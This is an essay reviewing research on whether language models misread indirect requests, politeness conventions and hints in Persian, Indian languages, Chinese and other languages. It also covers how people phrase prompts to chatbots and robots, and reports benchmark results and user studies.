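Someone who accepted every offer at once would score well in the column where taarof is out of place and badly in the column where it is expected, without knowing anything about Iran. The models' scores follow this pattern, and so do those of the non-Iranians. This is the best support TaarofBench gives to the view that models follow foreign conventions. It doesn't establish that the conventions are English ones, since "non-Iranian" covers most of the world and similar scores can hide different mistakes. The models did best on gifts, and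 Sadr and colleagues point out that Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also call for declining a gift at first.

### Requests and compliments in TaarofBench

The models did worst on two of the twelve topics in TaarofBench, making a request and responding to a compliment. In one request scenario, a barbecue host tells a neighbour to say if he would like anything else. Persian manners call for some hesitation, because a guest should avoid causing trouble. Llama 3, playing the neighbour, said it had been hoping to taste the kebabs and "wouldn't mind trying some". In another scenario, a shopper is struggling to reach a high shelf when a woman remarks that shops always keep the good things high up. Llama 3 replied, "Can you help me get it down?"

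Sadr and colleagues counted the second reply as a direct request for help, but on the scale Blum-Kulka's project used, it is conventionally indirect, and few English speakers would find it rude. The model was polite by English standards, but Persian manners require more reluctance in that scene. Checking only for politeness would have missed most of the problem. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of them fitted Persian expectations where taarof was called for.

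Replies to compliments are even better evidence of English habits. When a fellow student praises their handwriting, an Iranian student should play the praise down. In that role, Llama 3 said thank you and explained that it had been practising. The compliment has no hidden meaning, so poor inference can't explain the reply. The model understood the remark and answered as many English speakers would.

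However, this is evidence of how models speak. In the request scenarios above, the model makes the request, so a low score doesn't show that it would misunderstand an Iranian's request. Only 25.5% of the scenarios test whether the model recognizes a ritual phrase and responds suitably. In another 43.9% it has to begin the taarof itself, and in 30.6% it has to return and extend someone else's. Even the recognition scenarios measure understanding by the reply, and a model could recognize the driver's offer as ritual and accept it anyway, or insist on paying for a reason unrelated to taarof. In one scenario, GPT-4o refused a woman's offer to pay for dinner on the grounds that men customarily pay. It met expectations in 43.6% of scenarios when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when it was a man, although the expected behaviour was the same.

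Requests can also keep English features in translation. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five workplace emails from American English into Japanese, including one that asks a supervisor for more time. When the prompt only asked for a translation, GPT-4.5 kept the first names and added a general honorific such as *-san*, although Japanese business etiquette calls for a surname and job title. It switched to surnames when the prompt said that the reader was a Japanese supervisor, and began using job titles when the prompt also explained Japanese etiquette. The requests remained about as direct as before under all three prompts.

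This could mean that English directness survived the translation. But five emails contain only a handful of requests, and Ide's account of Japanese politeness suggests another explanation. All the Japanese versions used honorific verb forms to make the requests less imposing, so there may have been no need to make the sentences less direct as well.

### What changes when the prompt is in Persian

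Another result from TaarofBench counts against the stronger version of the view. When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on those where taarof was expected rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. DeepSeek V3 must therefore have learned a good deal about taarof that it didn't use in English. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, while Llama 3 and Dorna gained less (12.8 and 11.0 points).

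For the three larger models, the language of the conversation was a far stronger cue than being told it took place in Iran. They did about as well in English when the researchers removed the words "in Iran" from the prompt, while Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna lost 4.5.

The way models learn probably explains this. In Persian dialogue, people often decline an offer before accepting it, so a model that predicts Persian text well will tend to decline too. English text contains far fewer such exchanges. If this is right, the model follows the conventions of the language it is using, and an Iranian who writes in Persian will get more familiar responses than one who writes in English. The native speakers in the human study did not have this difficulty and scored 81.8% on the English version.

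Other tests found less benefit from using the local language. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their study in the survey languages of 16 societies and saw only modest improvements. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the real differences between them in either English or Arabic. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that local-language prompts mostly made answers about cultural values less accurate. When prompted in Arabic, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of the questions, compared with 46.5% in English.

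These findings may be compatible with the gains in Persian. Taarof is a way of talking, and many of its formulas are part of the language. Rating how acceptable something is in Algeria, however, requires facts that Arabic alone doesn't provide. Most requests probably fall between these two cases. A model can learn from the language which formulas people use, but not what a particular hint means in a particular family.

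### Teaching a model taarof

Sadr and colleagues also tried to improve Llama 3. They set aside 105 scenarios for testing and kept all variations of a scenario on the same side of the split. Llama 3 initially scored 37.2% on the test scenarios that called for taarof. Adding twelve worked examples to the prompt, one for each topic, raised its score to 57.6% without further training.

The researchers then trained the model on 532 labelled replies using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good replies, brought the score to 59.0%, hardly better than with the twelve examples. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of good and bad replies to the same scenario and trains the model to make the good reply more likely relative to the bad one. It brought the score to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' 81.8%.

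After training, the model no longer sat down at once when a professor offered it the better chair. It also began to decline help at first and to play down its achievements. The training doesn't seem to have made it use taarof everywhere, since its score on scenarios where taarof was out of place rose from 63.0% to 70.4% with preference optimization and to 77.8% with supervised fine-tuning. But only 27 of the test scenarios were of this kind, so the smaller rise amounts to two more correct replies.

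The near-native score also calls for caution because GPT-4 both wrote part of the training material and judged the results. The same norms, such as declining an offer at first, could appear in both the training and test scenarios. Oddly, after preference optimization the model did better on the new scenarios (79.5%) than on those it had trained on (68.4%), which suggests that the test set was easier or that chance played a part. Some of the benchmark's expected answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a boss suggests sushi to an employee who is allergic to seafood. The expected answer is for the employee not to mention dietary needs at first, and the trained model was marked wrong for saying it would choose a restaurant without seafood.

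### Indirect requests in four Indian languages

*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested comprehension more directly, with a benchmark of 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Native speakers wrote every item from scratch in its language. Most items mix in some English, and all are in Latin letters, as people in India often type. One of the five topics is speech acts, such as requests, offers and refusals.

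In a Hindi example, a mother enters her son's room at eleven in the morning and asks, *Beta, kya aaj chutti hai kya?* ("Son, is it a holiday today?"). She presumably knows the answer. A holiday would be a good reason to be in bed so late, so by asking she implies that he has none and hints that he should get up and do some work. The son can work this out from the time of day and what he knows about his mother, without a special rule of Hindi.

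Convention matters more when a woman answers an invitation with *Dekhte hain, try karungi* ("Let's see, I'll try"). Her literal words leave the matter open, but Hindi speakers recognize a polite refusal, because people avoid saying no outright and a guest who wanted to come would sound keener. Models predicted that she intended to go, a mistake that could lead an assistant organizing a dinner to count her as a guest.

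A Tamil host asks a departing guest *Enna avasaram?* ("What is the rush?") to urge him to stay longer. Models under-interpreted this, treating it as a question about a real emergency. A guest who made the same mistake would explain why he was in a hurry and leave, without noticing that the host had asked him to stay.

Singh and colleagues tested five models in three formats. In multiple-choice questions, the model picks one of four interpretations. In inference questions, it labels a claim about a short text as following from the text, contradicting it or neither. In the translation task, it translates a text into English, and a program called COMET scores the result, mainly by comparing it with a human translation. The table gives the models' average speech-act scores, with the lowest and highest in parentheses. Each model answered only about ten speech-act questions per language in each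 of the first two formats.

| Language | Multiple choice | Inference | Translation (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 98% (90–100%) | 58% (45–73%) | 0.73 (0.54–0.84) |
| Punjabi | 71% (33–100%) | 33% (11–56%) | 0.73 (0.49–0.82) |
| Tamil | 51% (33–89%) | 46% (33–67%) | 0.70 (0.54–0.82) |
| Malayalam | 80% (56–100%) | 56% (all models) | 0.63 (0.38–0.80) |

Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions and 33% on the inference questions. In Hindi, the models almost always chose the right meaning when it was listed as an option, but were much less reliable when they had to judge a single claim. Across all five topics, every model scored higher on multiple choice than on inference in every language. Listing options makes a test easier because it alerts the model that a hidden meaning might exist, and people don't list options in conversation.

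Google's Gemma 4 performed best overall on multiple choice and translation, although it is much smaller than two of the other models. One of those two, Sarvam, was specially trained in Indian languages, while Gemma 4 was not. Gemma 4 answered every multiple-choice question on speech acts correctly in Hindi, Punjabi and Malayalam, and 89% of them in Tamil. Even if English conventions kept models from understanding Indian requests, Gemma 4 could still recognize the right answer.

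### Whether literal errors show an English bias

Singh and colleagues included wrong options that matched the literal meaning. On questions where one of the three wrong options was clearly literal, the models chose it in 59.1% of their errors, compared with the 33.3% expected if their errors were random. This gap probably exaggerates the models' tendency to read literally, since a literal option repeats the words of the text and may look more plausible than the other wrong ones. But the results on the inference questions also suggest literal reading. When a claim contradicted what the speaker meant, the models answered that it followed from the text 53.8% of the time and answered correctly only 23.1% of the time.

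Taking indirect requests literally is not evidence of an English bias, because it is not an English habit. English speakers hear "Can you pass the salt?" as a request. Any hearer who doesn't know a convention, or can't work out a hint, has only the literal words to go on. Models also make such errors in English. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) found in *PILAPS* that over 84% of models' errors on indirect speech were literal readings in both English and Chinese.

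Several remarks that models misread in VakyArth would imply much the same thing in English. English-speaking hosts say "What's the rush?" to guests who are leaving, and "I'll try" is a common way to avoid promising to come to a party. A model that applied English conventions to these sentences would have had a good chance of understanding them. In a Punjabi item, an aunt greets a relative who has arrived late by saying that the VIP is here and the programme can begin. All five models took this as a warm welcome, though the sarcasm would be obvious in English too. In a Malayalam item, a father complains that he can't even breathe in his own house. The models took this as a breathing problem, though English speakers would also recognize the exaggeration.

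Some errors came from difficulty with the language itself. When Singh and colleagues put the multiple-choice questions into each language's own script, overall accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.5%. One model gained 23 points in Malayalam and another gained 17.8 in Tamil, although a few scores fell slightly. Changing the script doesn't change what a hint means or how Tamil hosts behave. In another Malayalam item, a speaker tells a friend not to come to the station gate and to wait where he is. Alibaba's Qwen3 translated this as "Come here". The request was direct, so the model's mistake was about its literal meaning. COMET gave the translation 0.78, but a native speaker gave it the lowest possible mark.

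Other items depend on local knowledge that English doesn't provide. In one, a Tamil mother tells departing guests to "wet your hands and go", a traditional way of inviting them to stay and eat. None of the five models interpreted this correctly. Three interpreted it as telling the guests to eat at home, and two as telling them to wash their hands. Unfamiliarity with the expression is enough to explain both answers, and an English speaker who didn't know it might well give either.

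In a clear case of English bias, a model would miss the local meaning and choose a different non-literal meaning that English speakers would expect. The closest example in VakyArth is a Punjabi aunt telling a younger relative that he looks thin. Singh and colleagues explain that this is a conventional way for an elder to show concern, whereas an English speaker might hear it as criticism. When asked whether the aunt was mocking her relative's health, Llama 3 said that she was. The other four models also missed the concern, but they answered that the text didn't make this clear.

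## The case that the gap comes from training data and model ability

The models that misread the Punjabi aunt may have been weak in Punjabi. On this view, a model misses indirect requests because it was trained on too little text in the language or is too small to learn much from that text. If so, English conventions have little to do with the errors, and the gap between languages should shrink as developers train better models on more text.

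If the gap comes from training data and model ability, a model should do best in whichever language makes up most of its training text, which may not be English. Its size should matter too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes size and some kinds of fine-tuning as important predictors of how well models interpret language in context. Tests in English and Chinese fit the prediction about training text fairly well, but larger models have not reliably had smaller gaps.

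### Indirect speech in English and Mandarin

The main evidence comes from PILAPS, a test of implied meaning by Cao and colleagues. It has 943 multiple-choice questions in English and 943 in Mandarin Chinese, covering eight kinds of inference, including irony, humour, deceit and indirect speech.

The indirect-speech questions come closest to requests. Each describes an everyday scene that ends in a remark, and the model chooses one of four interpretations. Not all of the remarks are requests. In one scene, a boy who has accidentally tripped his friend says, "Everybody's being wild," and the correct answer is that he means it wasn't his fault.

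Cao and colleagues took these questions from an English test. Three AI models adapted each one into Chinese, changing names, places and idioms where necessary, and annotators chose the best version and corrected it. The researchers tested four models developed mainly in an English-language setting and four mainly in a Chinese one. The table shows each model's score on indirect speech and its size, measured by the number of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts).

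| Model | Origin | Size | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | English | undisclosed | 96.67% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | English | 70 billion | 95.00% | 83.33% |
| Llama-3-8B | English | 8 billion | 75.00% | 75.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | English | 3 billion | 88.33% | 36.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Chinese | 284 billion | 93.33% | 98.33% |
| Qwen3-32B | Chinese | 32 billion | 80.00% | 90.00% |
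| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 8 billion | 85.00% | 90.00% |
| Qwen3-4B | Chinese | 4 billion | 80.00% | 73.33% |

Guessing would score 25%, so Llama-3.2-3B understood little of the Chinese version. Each score is based on only 60 answers, because each model answered 20 questions per language under three wordings of the instructions. Llama-3.2-3B gave 38 of the eight models' 92 wrong answers in Chinese. The other seven together made slightly fewer mistakes in Chinese (54) than in English (57). The scores therefore show that one small model struggles with Chinese, and they show no general difficulty with Chinese hints.

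English conventions can't easily explain that model's low score, since the larger Llama models also learned mainly from English text and scored far higher. Small size doesn't fully explain it either. Cao and colleagues separately tested four other models of about the same size, none from a Chinese developer, and three scored higher on indirect speech in Chinese than in English.

### The reversal by model origin

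Across all the tasks in PILAPS, English-origin and Chinese-origin models scored about the same in English, averaging 66.08% and 67.43%. In Chinese, the English-origin models averaged 56.34%, while the Chinese-origin models averaged 70.71%.

Anyone who looked only at the average of all eight models would have missed this. It was 66.76% in English and 63.52% in Chinese, and a logistic regression found no significant overall difference between the languages. Cao and colleagues then let the effect of language differ by origin. In such a regression, a coefficient b multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^b. Switching to Chinese had a coefficient of −0.295 for the English-origin models, and the Chinese-origin models had an extra +0.501 on top of that:

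English origin: e^(−0.295) ≈ 0.74

Chinese origin: e^(−0.295 + 0.501) ≈ 1.23

The odds of a correct answer fell by about 26% for one group and rose by about 23% for the other. The difference between the groups remained significant no matter which model the researchers left out.

Cao and colleagues suggest that training text may explain the reversal. Only about 8% of the training mixture for the Llama 3 models was multilingual, while DeepSeek has reported a heavy emphasis on Chinese. But more Chinese text also includes more conversations between Chinese people, so a model may learn their conventions along with their vocabulary. We can't tell from the reversal alone which of these matters.

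The design of PILAPS allows a partial check. Most of its Chinese questions keep the implied meaning of an English original, so a model that applied English conventions to them would usually be right. The exceptions are 60 questions based on the Chinese sitcom *My Own Swordsman*, whose English counterparts are 60 questions based on *The Big Bang Theory*. If the English-origin models mainly lacked knowledge of Chinese conventions, they should have fallen further behind on the sitcom questions than on the adapted ones.

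The extra coefficient for Chinese-origin models was 0.456 on the sitcom questions, 0.463 on short adapted dialogues and 0.723 on adapted stories, and these figures did not differ significantly. Sixty questions may be too few to reveal a modest effect, and none of them is in the indirect-speech category. Still, the pattern suggests that the English-origin models had trouble with Chinese in general.

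A similar pattern appears in tasks with no implied meaning. *XLGoBench* (2026) gave models algorithmic problems in several languages. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did better in Chinese than in English on one graph problem, where knowing Chinese manners cannot help. It did about equally well in the two languages on the other tasks.

Cao and colleagues nevertheless treat origin as a description, not a cause. Three of their four Chinese-origin models belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and three of the four English-origin models belong to Meta's Llama 3 family. Any other difference between those families, such as their alignment training, would look like an effect of origin. Separating the causes would require more model families and fuller records of each model's training data. One English-origin model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, also did about equally well in both languages, scoring 93.46% overall in English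 and 92.87% in Chinese.

### Longer dialogue and native speakers

The sitcom questions cover humour, irony and what Cao and colleagues call "maxims", meaning remarks that imply something by breaking one of Grice's maxims. In one of these, which is very close to a hint, Mark tells Tom he is ready to go home, and Tom objects that he has only just arrived. Mark replies, "Good, perfect timing," implying that Tom can take him home straight away.

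Every model did worse on these longer dialogues than on short stories that tested the same three kinds of inference. The average fell from 65% to 50% in English and from 61% to 48% in Chinese, and the drop did not differ significantly between the languages. The models seem to struggle with longer exchanges because of limited general ability, so more knowledge of Chinese would not solve the problem.

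Ten native speakers of each language, all from the University of Cambridge, answered the same sitcom questions.

| Language | Who answered | Humour | Irony | Maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Native speakers | 66.0% | 85.0% | 79.0% |
| English | Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78.3% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| English | Average of eight models | 41.7% | 54.4% | 52.7% |
| Chinese | Native speakers | 66.5% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
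| Chinese | Gemini-3.5-Flash | 85.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | Average of eight models | 42.3% | 52.3% | 49.0% |

Most models scored well below the native speakers, but Gemini-3.5-Flash outscored the native speakers on everything except the Chinese maxims, where it was one point behind. This is good evidence that better models can overcome the difficulty. It doesn't extend directly to requests, because Cao and colleagues collected native speakers' answers only for the sitcom questions, which don't cover indirect speech.

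### Literal errors and reasoning prompts

Literal readings made up 95% of the models' errors on indirect speech in English and 87% in Chinese. If models read indirect speech literally mainly because they know too little of a language, literal readings should make up a larger share of errors in Chinese for models that know less Chinese than English. For the largest Llama, one of the English-origin models, the share was smaller in Chinese (71%) than in English (84%), averaged over six kinds of short story, although it made many more errors in Chinese.

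People make this mistake less often. On the Chinese irony questions from the sitcom, 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15% of the native speakers' errors. The 15% is a rough figure because the native speakers made only 20 errors on those questions, but literal errors made up a larger share of models' errors than of people's on all three kinds of sitcom question in both languages.

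The researchers also tried two ways of making the models reason before answering. Chain-of-thought prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, while theory-of-mind prompts asked what the speaker was thinking or intended. Some models can reason at length without being prompted to, so the researchers switched this off or minimized it.

Neither kind of prompt helped every model. Theory-of-mind prompts raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 66.76% to 70.56% in English and from 54.33% to 60.82% in Chinese. The prompts gave it no new information about Chinese, so missing knowledge can't explain all of its errors in that language. Llama-3.2-3B improved in English but did slightly worse in Chinese, perhaps because it could not reason well enough in Chinese to benefit. Gemini-3.5-Flash did slightly worse with both kinds of prompt.

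Chain-of-thought prompts helped most with short, indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, but they slightly increased the share of literal errors. Theory-of-mind prompts reduced that share. Models that avoided the literal meaning sometimes chose a different wrong interpretation. Average scores also varied by about 1.5 percentage points with the wording of the reasoning prompts.

### Whether larger models have smaller gaps

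PILAPS gives little support to the idea that size closes the gap between languages. Larger models did better overall but still scored higher in one language than the other. Between the 3-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the overall score rose by about 16 points in English and 18 in Chinese, so the English lead only narrowed from 14.9 points to 12.4. In the Qwen3 family, the Chinese lead grew with size, from 0.7 points to 4.1.

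*MultiPragEval* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an older test, had more encouraging results. It tested 15 models on 300 questions in each of English, German, Korean and Chinese. In one question, a boy explains a pile of oranges in his kitchen by saying that his uncle lives in Florida, and the model has to infer that the uncle sent them. In the German version, the uncle runs a vineyard in Freiburg and the house is full of wine.

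Anthropic's Claude 3 and Mistral's models each came in three sizes. In both families, the gap between English and Chinese was smallest for the largest model and largest for the middle one.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 15.8 points | 17.8 points | 8.3 points |
| Mistral | 17.5 points | 27.4 points | 6.7 points |

Park and colleagues thought that larger amounts of English training text probably explained why most models did best in English. They also compared the models' English scores with their scores on other tests. MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, ranked the models in almost the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match). Understanding of implied meaning seems to improve with general ability, although the study had no human baseline, and its questions were first written in Korean, the language in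 which the best models scored highest.

*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents tasks in a simulated environment with apps such as email and a calendar. Although the study was not about implied meaning, the agents' success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower in ten other languages than in English. The gap did not close with model size in the one model family where the researchers tested this. They estimate that the agents caused only 55% of the gap, faulty translations 35%, and errors in the automatic grading the rest.

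Most of these tasks are direct requests, and some of the failures came from grammar. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian lack the articles and regular plural endings of English, so it can be unclear whether a user means one message or several. As a result, agents sometimes did more than the user wanted.

The best models may nonetheless be overcoming the gap. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on exam questions in 91 languages with their scores on English translations of the same questions. GPT-5.5 scored 77.5% in the original languages and 71.3% in English, while a small Llama model scored 34.7% and 47.0%. All four commercial models did better in the original languages on average, though flawed translations may have contributed. Among models with downloadable weights, the researchers found no reliable evidence that the gap narrowed with size. A likely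 explanation is that the leading models differ from the others in training data as well as size. Size did not guarantee better results on Indian requests either, since Gemma 4 outperformed two much larger models in the test by Singh and colleagues.

### How much of the gap is ordinary comprehension

A model cannot understand a hint if it doesn't understand the sentence. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, tested this more basic ability in 12 languages. A typical question was whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary. The researchers asked 40 native speakers of each language and three models, running each model 40 times.

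The native speakers did about equally well in every language, but the models did better in some languages than in others. The table shows the estimated accuracy in five of the languages. Guessing would score 50%.

| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Chinese | 97% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
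| Arabic | 95% | 77% | 79% | 74% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

If these models also missed most Japanese hints, poor comprehension would be a more obvious explanation than their habits of politeness. Stronger models have since overtaken all three, but the same doubt applies to any test of hints that doesn't check plain comprehension separately.

The results are hard to explain by the amount of training text alone. None of the models did best in English, and GPT-4o scored 92% in Catalan, which has far fewer speakers. DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese company, did worse in Chinese than the two American models. Moskvina and colleagues found that accuracy was higher in languages similar to Spanish. They suggest that tokenization, the way a model splits text into pieces, may suit some languages better than others. The number of speakers mattered more for languages that don't use the Latin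 alphabet. Tamil and Persian are in this group, but the study didn't test them.

MultiPragEval makes it possible to estimate how much of a gap comes from ordinary comprehension, because it included separate questions about literal meaning. Mistral-Small answered 92.22% of these correctly in English and 82.78% in Chinese. On implied meaning, it scored 51.11% in English. If it had lost only the same proportion there, its score in Chinese would have been

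51.11 × (82.78 / 92.22) ≈ 45.9%

Its actual score was 33.61%, so ordinary comprehension would account for about 5 of the 17.5 points it lost. By the same calculation, ordinary comprehension would explain less than half of the loss for seven of the eight commercial models. The estimate is rough because the literal questions were much easier, and a weak grasp of Chinese may lower scores more on hard questions.

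In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same articles in different languages and always asked the questions in English. In 16 languages, from Icelandic to Fon, a language of Benin, scores on the harder questions averaged about 17% lower than when the models read the articles in English. But the gap was largest on simple reading questions, which asked the models to find or reorganize information in the text, and it did not grow steadily as questions required more inference.

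The scoring may have exaggerated the loss because it counted words shared with an English reference answer, and a model that had read the English article could reuse its wording. Even Portuguese, which has plenty of digital text, showed most of the loss. On average, da Silva and Eicher did find larger gaps in languages with fewer digital resources, though Swahili did better than Portuguese.

### What English and Chinese cannot settle

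English and Mandarin both have a great deal of text and many developers working on them, so a model that understands hints equally well in both may still do badly in Tamil or Persian. *DEPART* (2026) found that performance across 18 benchmarks was lower in languages with fewer resources, and that measurable features of languages explained 79% to 92% of the variation between them. This fits the view that data matters most, but we can't tell from it what the missing data would have taught the model.

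One thing models lack is local knowledge. Romanou and colleagues separated widely documented facts about a region from those recorded mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and traditional cooking. The four commercial models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on the local facts. Gemini-3.5-Flash answered 75.2% of the local questions correctly in the original language and 63.3% in English. Models also made better use of taarof when prompted in Persian. A model needs similar knowledge to understand that a Tamil host who tells guests to wet their hands is inviting them to eat, and it is unlikely to learn this from English text.

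For languages with little training data, the two explanations overlap. A model trained on little Tamil text will have a weak grasp of the grammar and will also have seen few examples of how Tamil speakers make indirect requests. Training on more conversations between Tamil speakers could improve both. Training on more Tamil text translated from English might teach the model the grammar but leave it with English conventions for making requests.

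## The case that people speak plainly to machines

People may phrase requests to a model more directly than they would to another person, though both explanations so far assume they phrase them in much the same way. In Brown and Levinson's theory, politeness protects face, a person's public self-image, which a chatbot does not have. Users might therefore skip the politeness and just say what they want. Korean and Australian users would then type much the same requests, and a model's poor grasp of Korean hints would seldom matter.

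None of the researchers discussed below makes this whole argument, so it has to be built from their premises. The main premise comes from *How to Do Things with Prompts*, in which Šekrst and Karlić (2026) argue that softening a request serves no purpose when the system has "no face to save". *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) adds that users may see an assistant as a tool and care more about clarity and efficiency than politeness. The conclusion that differences between languages then matter little is an inference. Šekrst and Karlić would probably resist it, because they expect that languages with more elaborate politeness marking, such as Japanese and Korean, could give different results from English.

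The argument also leaves out the user's own face. In Brown and Levinson's theory, speakers may want to protect their own face as well as the listener's. Someone asking a chatbot about an embarrassing rash, or a task they should have mastered years ago, may approach the subject indirectly for their own sake.

### What people type to ChatGPT

Šekrst and Karlić compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The prompts came from ShareChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users chose to make public. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each prompt, GPT 5.5 made a second pass, and the two linguists checked and corrected the labels. Politeness markers included "please", "could you", "thank you" and "hello".

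Almost all the prompts asked for information or for a task. The table gives the main changes.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with a politeness marker | 16.2% | 10.9% |
| Requests that were indirect | 34.3% | 41.7% |
| Task requests that left the action unnamed | 37.1% | 52.0% |

The argument predicts the fall in politeness markers but not the other two changes. People with no reason to be indirect should use more imperatives, but the share of requests containing one fell from 34.1% to 28.0%.

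The kinds of indirect request that became more common partly explain the puzzle. The next table uses Šekrst and Karlić's counts to show each kind as a share of all requests, including requests for information.

| Kind of indirect request | Example | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "I need this song translated." | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Question | "Can you translate this song?" | 8.5% | 5.2% |
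| Fragment | "Translation into French." | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Pasted material | Song lyrics with no instruction | 3.9% | 7.6% |

Fragments and pasted material account for the whole increase in the share of indirect requests. Without them, the share would have fallen from 26.1% to 25.0%. The polite "Can you...?" question became less common.

This indirectness differs from the kind that cross-cultural research describes. A guest who remarks on the cold leaves the request unsaid out of consideration for the host, whereas a user who types "to English" under a paragraph is saving effort. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that in 2023 the same user would have written "translate this to English", and has since learned that the system can infer the verb.

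Some researchers would not call such prompts indirect. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, a study of cooking conversations, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) treated "Next step" as a direct request, though not a full sentence. If Šekrst and Karlić had counted fragments as direct, the indirect share would have risen only from 30.0% to 32.6%. Blum-Kulka's project would also have counted many of the statements in their study as direct.

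The third change, in how often users name the action, doesn't depend on this choice. Part of it comes from follow-up prompts such as "Do the same for the rest", which made up more of the 2025 sample. But in opening prompts alone, the share of task requests that didn't name the action rose from 32.4% to 44.6%. These requests are brief but not plain, because the model has to infer what the user wants. A user who pastes in an essay and nothing else, for example, might want corrections, a summary or an opinion.

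The information needed for such guesses is mostly in the conversation or the pasted text, and rarely includes how people in the user's country ask for favours. The argument therefore still holds in a weaker form. Users do leave things unsaid, but perhaps not in ways that vary much with culture.

### How far the English figures can be trusted

People choose which conversations to share, and they may prefer the successful or funny ones. ChatGPT also gained many users between 2023 and 2025. The newcomers may write differently, so individual users may not have changed how they write. Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge both problems and report that a preliminary sample from Reddit communities where people discuss prompting gave the opposite results. Technical users tend to write longer prompts that state every requirement.

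The reason for the change is also uncertain. Šekrst and Karlić rule out politeness as a motive for indirectness on the grounds that a chatbot has no face, a premise they took from theory and did not measure. The decline of "Can you...?" supports their view, but counting forms cannot show what users were thinking.

Users describe themselves as much more polite than counts of polite words in their prompts suggest. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reported a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people in which 70% said they were polite to AI, and 12% of respondents gave fear of the consequences as one reason. The survey result is compatible with the counts, since someone who says "please" once in a long conversation may fairly call themselves polite even if most of their prompts don't include the word.

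### Whether people ask other people differently

A low rate of politeness means little without a comparison. People also leave out "please" when asking a relative for the pickles.

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared customers' messages to human service agents with messages to chatbots. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each message on six qualities. Messages to people scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality and 5.3% higher for grammar, but the clarity of requests did not differ significantly. This supports the claim that people are blunter with machines, but not the claim that they are clearer.

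A German experiment found a larger contrast. In *Do we mitigate face-threatening acts even when communicating with faceless robotic arms?*, Coelho, Sanchez-Stockhammer and colleagues (2026) had 13 people assemble an IKEA shelf, either with another person or with a robotic arm that researchers secretly controlled. The table excludes the many recorded utterances that only sought an answer, such as "What should I do now?", and gives shares of the remaining requests, 260 to the robot and 32 to a person.

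| Form of request | To the robot | To a person |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 79% | 47% |
| Conventionally indirect | 19% | 16% |
| Less conventional indirect forms | 2% | 38% |

Coelho and colleagues conclude that participants treated the robot as a subordinate and put the task before face. Participants gave the robot 47 orders in the infinitive, a form common on German signs and in recipes, and never used it with a human partner. Yet they also used words like *bitte* ("please") only with the robot, seven times in total and always with a direct request.

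The job may explain much of the contrast. Two people building a shelf can plan together, and 11 of the 12 less conventional requests between people were statements such as "I would say each of us does one side", which is closer to a proposal between equals than to a remark about a cold room. The arm could say little and had to be told when to hold something and when to let go, so short commands suited it. Only three pairs took part in the condition where people worked with each other.

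Individual differences also count against the idea that everyone adopts the same plain style with a machine. Elsweiler and colleagues analysed 30 conversations in which native English speakers followed a recipe with a chat assistant played by a researcher. Sixteen users were terse and often typed just "next". Another seven regularly thanked the assistant, praised its answers or accepted its apologies, and six asked many questions but were only moderately polite. The remaining user was the politest and avoided direct requests altogether, preferring hints such as "I'm ready for the next step". This user never wrote "please", so a count of that word would have missed their politeness.

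Simulated conversations are a poor substitute for such recordings. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* compared real users with language models playing users and found the models far more courteous. A developer who tests an assistant only on simulated conversations will see too few blunt requests.

### Requests to robots in English and Korean

If people speak plainly to machines, differences between languages should be smaller when people talk to machines than when they talk to each other. The best test of this is a pair of experiments with robots.

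In *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018) asked 49 English-speaking participants to give three orders to a small wheeled robot controlled by a hidden operator. Some ordered food from the robot in a pretend restaurant, and others told it which towers of cans to knock over. For about half the participants, the robot took indirect requests literally. If someone said "I need a salad", it thanked them for the interesting fact and asked for their order again.

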